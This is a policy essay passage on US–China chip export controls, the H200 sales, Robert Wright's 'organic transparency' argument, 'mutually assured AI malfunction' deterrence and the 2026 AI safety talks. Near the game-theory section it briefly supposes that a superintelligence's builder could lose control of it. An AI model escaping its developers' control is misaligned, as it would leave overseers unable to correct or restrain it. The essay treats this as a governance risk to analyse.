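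On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Ten days after this "50% rule", China announced much broader rare earth controls. They covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. Trump then threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

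Wright discussed the dispute with the consultant Paul Triolo on 17 October in *The US-China Microchip-Minerals Showdown*. In the published outline, Wright (2025) called the 50% rule "the real escalation" and US policy towards China a "cognitive empathy failure". The sequence of events partly supports him, since the American rule came first. But China had been licensing rare earths since April, in response to tariffs, and it probably needed more than ten days to prepare controls this elaborate.

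On 30 October Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the 50% rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls. The episode looks much more like a security-dilemma spiral than anything in the first two years of the chip controls, although it ended in a bargain within about five weeks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the United States has "escalation dominance" in a trade war with China, meaning that it can win at each higher level of conflict, but the truce looked more like a draw.

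### The decision to sell the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. He had concluded that the security risk was fairly low because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to a source cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025).

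That reasoning is weaker than it sounds because Huawei can offer a powerful system but cannot make very many. It makes up for its slow chips by connecting more of them, 384 in one system where Nvidia connects 72. CFR's estimate for three million H200s is about China's total computing power, and the sales could matter a great deal to that total. Tom Wright of Brookings called the decision "catastrophic", one of several hostile reactions that Quartz collected.

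Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* makes a better argument for the sales. It contends that continued controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. It notes that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, had already built a model with Ascend chips and was selling access to it far more cheaply than American competitors. The argument depends on how soon much more powerful AI arrives. Market share matters a lot if AI is mainly a contest to sell useful services, but giving China more compute is a much bigger risk if a brief lead could become permanent, as Amodei thinks possible.

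Chinese companies were eager to buy the chips, according to The New York Times, but selling them proved difficult. Within days, David Sacks, the White House official who had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei, was complaining that "they're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). The Chinese government told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, but the US terms allowed Chinese customers to use the H200 only inside China. In its annual report for the 2026 financial year, Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market. By then, easing the US controls was no longer enough to win back Nvidia's lost customers.

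## 2026: the race to superintelligence and the chances of a US–China agreement

On 23 June 2026 Wright published *The God Test*, a book for general readers about how AI became so capable and how people might keep control of it. Kuo told his podcast audience in *But China!* that China and the chip controls matter more to the book than many readers will expect.

Wright's argument starts from dangers that cross borders. Besides the hacking bots he wrote about in 2023, he now stresses biological weapons, which AI makes easier to build. A pandemic that began in one country would reach the rest. In an interview on *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), Wright concludes that no country can protect itself through its own laws alone. It also has to know that people elsewhere are not building certain kinds of AI.

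### Organic transparency

Wright thinks verifying an AI agreement will be harder than checking on nuclear weapons. He told Goldsmith, in an interview also called *The God Test*, that a pause in training large new models would be easiest to verify, because a huge cluster of computers is not hard to spot. Other agreements would depend on what the computers are doing, which an outsider cannot see. In Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, Nathan Labenz mentioned proposals for chips that would report their location, or whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. Engineers still have to develop much of this technology.

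Since Wright expects formal inspection to miss too much, he wants to add what he calls organic transparency. Countries whose people trade, study and travel together learn a lot about each other informally. Scientists have drinks after a conference, and businesspeople hear what is going on in corporate labs. Wright thinks this kind of contact is part of the reason Americans in the Cold War felt sure that France and Britain were not secretly plotting against them. On this view, the chip controls do damage both by cutting off some of the business between the US and China and by making the rest of the relationship more hostile.

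Two of Wright's own examples count against this idea. He told Goldsmith that the world should have demanded more openness after COVID-19, since nobody could rule out a leak from a Chinese laboratory. But American scientists had collaborated with the Wuhan Institute of Virology for years, and the US government had funded some of its research, yet that contact did not settle what had happened there. He also told Labenz a story, which he believes but has not confirmed, that about thirty years ago American spies hid listening devices in a plane that Boeing supplied for China's leader. Wright's point was that most Chinese people know this story and most Americans don't, but the story also gives Chinese officials a reason to see friendly business contact as a cover for spying.

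Goldsmith doubted the comparison with Cold War allies, because the United States paid for much of their defence and could expect cooperation in return. He also pointed to the treaty banning biological weapons, which he considers a failure. The same equipment can be used for medicine and weapons, much of it is in private or university labs, and governments never found a good way to check compliance. Wright replied that this treaty has no enforcement mechanism even on paper, and that the chemical weapons treaty, which provides for sanctions, is more promising. That helps his case for international rules in general, but it makes the case depend more on formal enforcement and less on informal contact.

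### "But China" and the risk of a first strike

The "But China" argument is that the United States can't regulate or slow AI because China would then get ahead. Wright thinks some people in Silicon Valley use it as a convenient excuse. He considers Dario Amodei sincere, but he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, that Amodei's idea of an existential race with China is a "suicidal ideology". Anthropic declined to comment.

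Wright had already warned that a race would lead companies to skimp on testing, and he now had an example. He told Goldsmith that OpenAI had brought forward a model's release after DeepSeek's success, and that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had shown that the company did not put the model through its usual checks. This is decent evidence that competition reduces testing, but weaker evidence about rivalry between governments, because OpenAI also has American competitors. An agreement with Beijing would leave in place the pressure AI companies put on one another, which Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, suggests is the strongest they face.

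Wright also thinks that a race could produce the authoritarianism it is supposed to prevent. If AI disrupts jobs, families and politics all at once, the disorder will help anyone who wants to seize power, and he suspects that China would be better than the United States at keeping order. This is speculation, but people who talk only about winning leave out this risk.

The "But China" argument may also be less of an obstacle to regulation than Wright suggests. By June the Trump administration, though still worried about China, had arranged to review powerful models before release, an idea it had mocked under Biden. The arrangement was voluntary, and Wright traced it to one model, Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed officials.

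His most serious objection concerns war. In March 2025 Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published a paper called "Superintelligence Strategy". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. If two rival powers both believe that whoever builds it first will dominate the other completely, the one behind has a strong incentive to stop the leader as it gets close, by sabotaging its computers or even bombing its data centres.

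The paper describes this as somewhat reassuring, because if each country knows that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack, neither may try. It calls this standoff "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the mutually assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Wright explained why he did not expect the standoff to be stable in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, published the same day as the paper. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but governments could disagree about whether a new data centre or a new model was a bid for dominance. His example was the chip controls, which all three authors supported and which he suspected China found far more threatening than American officials realised. This kind of deterrence would require each side to know when the other felt threatened, and he thinks Washington lacks that cognitive empathy.

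Goldsmith questioned whether the United States would really use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, since chaos in China would wreck the world economy. Wright answered that Chinese leaders' fears could start a war whatever American leaders intended. He's right, but fear would also hold China's leaders back, because attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country is an enormous gamble. They would have to be fairly sure that the Americans were about to succeed, that success would be decisive and that the attack would work.

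It also isn't obvious that the danger is a reason to oppose chip controls in particular. Wright told Rozenshtein that he wants a balance in which neither country dominates AI. But if a lead of two or three months is decisive, two evenly matched countries would each have to worry that the other was about to finish first. The danger is a much better argument against racing at all than for letting China keep up.

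### What a lead might buy

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argued that nobody could enforce a joint halt. He wrote that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He therefore wanted the United States to sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

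Amodei argues that withholding chips would slow China down, and that democracies could use the extra time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and he expects the most important period in AI to fall within those years. He also fears that a government could use such AI at home to read everyone's messages and find dissent before it spread. That concern would remain even if Wright were correct that China doesn't want to export its system.

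Labenz gave Wright a more specific version of the plan, as he understood it from people at Anthropic. Making superintelligence safe may be so hard that researchers will need help from powerful AI. There would then be a critical period in which humans stop being the most capable minds, and whoever was ahead could use the lead to slow down and be careful. Labenz thought Anthropic was counting on perhaps three to six months, in 2028 or 2029. He was presenting the best case for the plan and said he didn't like the odds himself.

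Wright replied that racing ahead invites the attack described in "Superintelligence Strategy". He added that if the handover is so delicate, it makes sense to slow down now and use the time to work out an agreement.

Another weakness of the plan is that a lead improves safety only if the leader slows down. Amodei wants laws to restrain the race among American companies, but he acknowledged that US policymakers had mostly rejected even modest measures. The lead may also be too short to be much use. China has far less computing power, but its best models trail the American ones by only a few months. Amodei could answer that computing power will matter more once AI does most of the research, but nobody can check that yet.

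In June Anthropic said that slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing", though any pause would be extremely hard to enforce. Wright welcomed the statement but asked why a company that had predicted this moment for years was only now proposing to study how a pause might work. Labenz said people had been thinking about it for years but had found few good ideas and little support for them.

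### When would restraint pay?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whose biography now lists a post at Anthropic, asked Wright what may be the hardest question. He said that even the most hawkish Americans would like to cooperate with China if they could, just as nuclear strategists in the 1950s would have been glad to be friends with the Soviet Union. People disagree about whether cooperation is feasible, given what each side stands to gain by cheating.

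A simple game can illustrate this, though it is not Wright's and its numbers are invented. China and the United States each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. China's payoffs are as follows, and the American ones mirror them.

| | US restrains | US races |
|---|---|---|
| China restrains | 4 | 0 |
| China races | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone gets nothing. China's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, and 2 if both race. If China's leaders think the United States will hold back with probability *p*, their expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 2/3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back.

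Wright fears that the chip controls lower *p*. A defender of the controls could answer that they also make racing less rewarding. Suppose that, without enough chips, China would gain only 1 from racing alone. Racing would then be worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, and restraint would be the better choice once *p* is above 2/5. The threshold would fall further if the shortage also reduced what China gets when both countries race. If China's leaders put the chance of American restraint at one half, they would race without the controls and hold back with them. But if the controls lowered that estimate to 3/10, they would race anyway. The effect therefore depends on whether the controls reduce trust more than they reduce the rewards of racing.

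Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. A country would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back, because 5 is more than the 4 it would get by holding back too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust can't solve but enforcement could. If penalties took 2 from a country that raced alone, racing alone would be worth 3 again, and trust would once more be enough.

The first-strike argument assumes that both sides expect superintelligence to bring total dominance, but that expectation would also make racing alone look extremely attractive. Wright therefore can't easily use this assumption to show how dangerous a race is and then rely on better relations to end it. He could resolve this difficulty by persuading both governments that the winner would probably lose control of what it built, which would make racing alone much less attractive.

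The controls could also change American incentives. A president who thinks China can't catch up may see more to gain from racing, and the United States would then be the country unwilling to slow down.

### The talks of 2024 to 2026

The controls had been in force for 19 months when American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation complained there about US technology restrictions. Even so, the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons followed in November. Wright told Rozenshtein that two countries on bad terms can still "work out some deals", but that a few separate deals probably won't be enough.

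Thorbecke writes that official contact on AI safety stopped for two years before the two governments said they would resume it. The export controls probably don't fully explain the gap, since they had not prevented the Geneva meeting. Washington had a new administration with little interest in the subject, and in 2025 the two countries were fighting a trade war. Thorbecke also reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. She ties this fear to Washington's use of "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. The warning may have been a bargaining move, but it lends Wright some support, since it is what one would expect if the controls had made Chinese officials suspicious of American safety proposals.

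Chinese and Western groups had stayed in contact under the export controls, holding a dozen informal meetings since 2023 for AI experts and for officials acting in a private capacity. The research group Concordia AI was also able to establish that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year. Outsiders could still learn a fair amount about Chinese AI, which suggests that the controls had not destroyed organic transparency.

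Wright credited the revival of official talks mainly to alarm over Mythos, but relations had also improved since the trade truce of October 2025. Trump's offer of H200 chips was probably not decisive, because Beijing was reluctant to let companies buy them.

The new talks took place alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during economic consultations in September. Thorbecke had urged the governments to keep AI safety separate from trade, so that neither could offer safety promises in exchange for chips or lower tariffs.

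Later that month Xi spent three days in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and improve crisis communication between their militaries. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reluctance is the other half of the problem in the payoff example, because more Chinese trust would not help much if the American president would rather keep the lead.

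Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which hosted a summit of Pacific economies on 18 and 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

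EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military pledge will work. Nothing announced so far limits the models that either country may train or lets inspectors into a data centre. Wright already thought rivals could make deals of this kind, so they don't test his claim that hostility will prevent a more demanding one.

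Both governments kept restricting technology while they talked. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register sales in advance, according to ChinaTalk. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, so foreigners could keep studying many Chinese models. The US government closed a gap in its own rules that had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that chips for centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies would need a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, during the Shenzhen summit, but did not stop Trump and Xi from agreeing on military AI.
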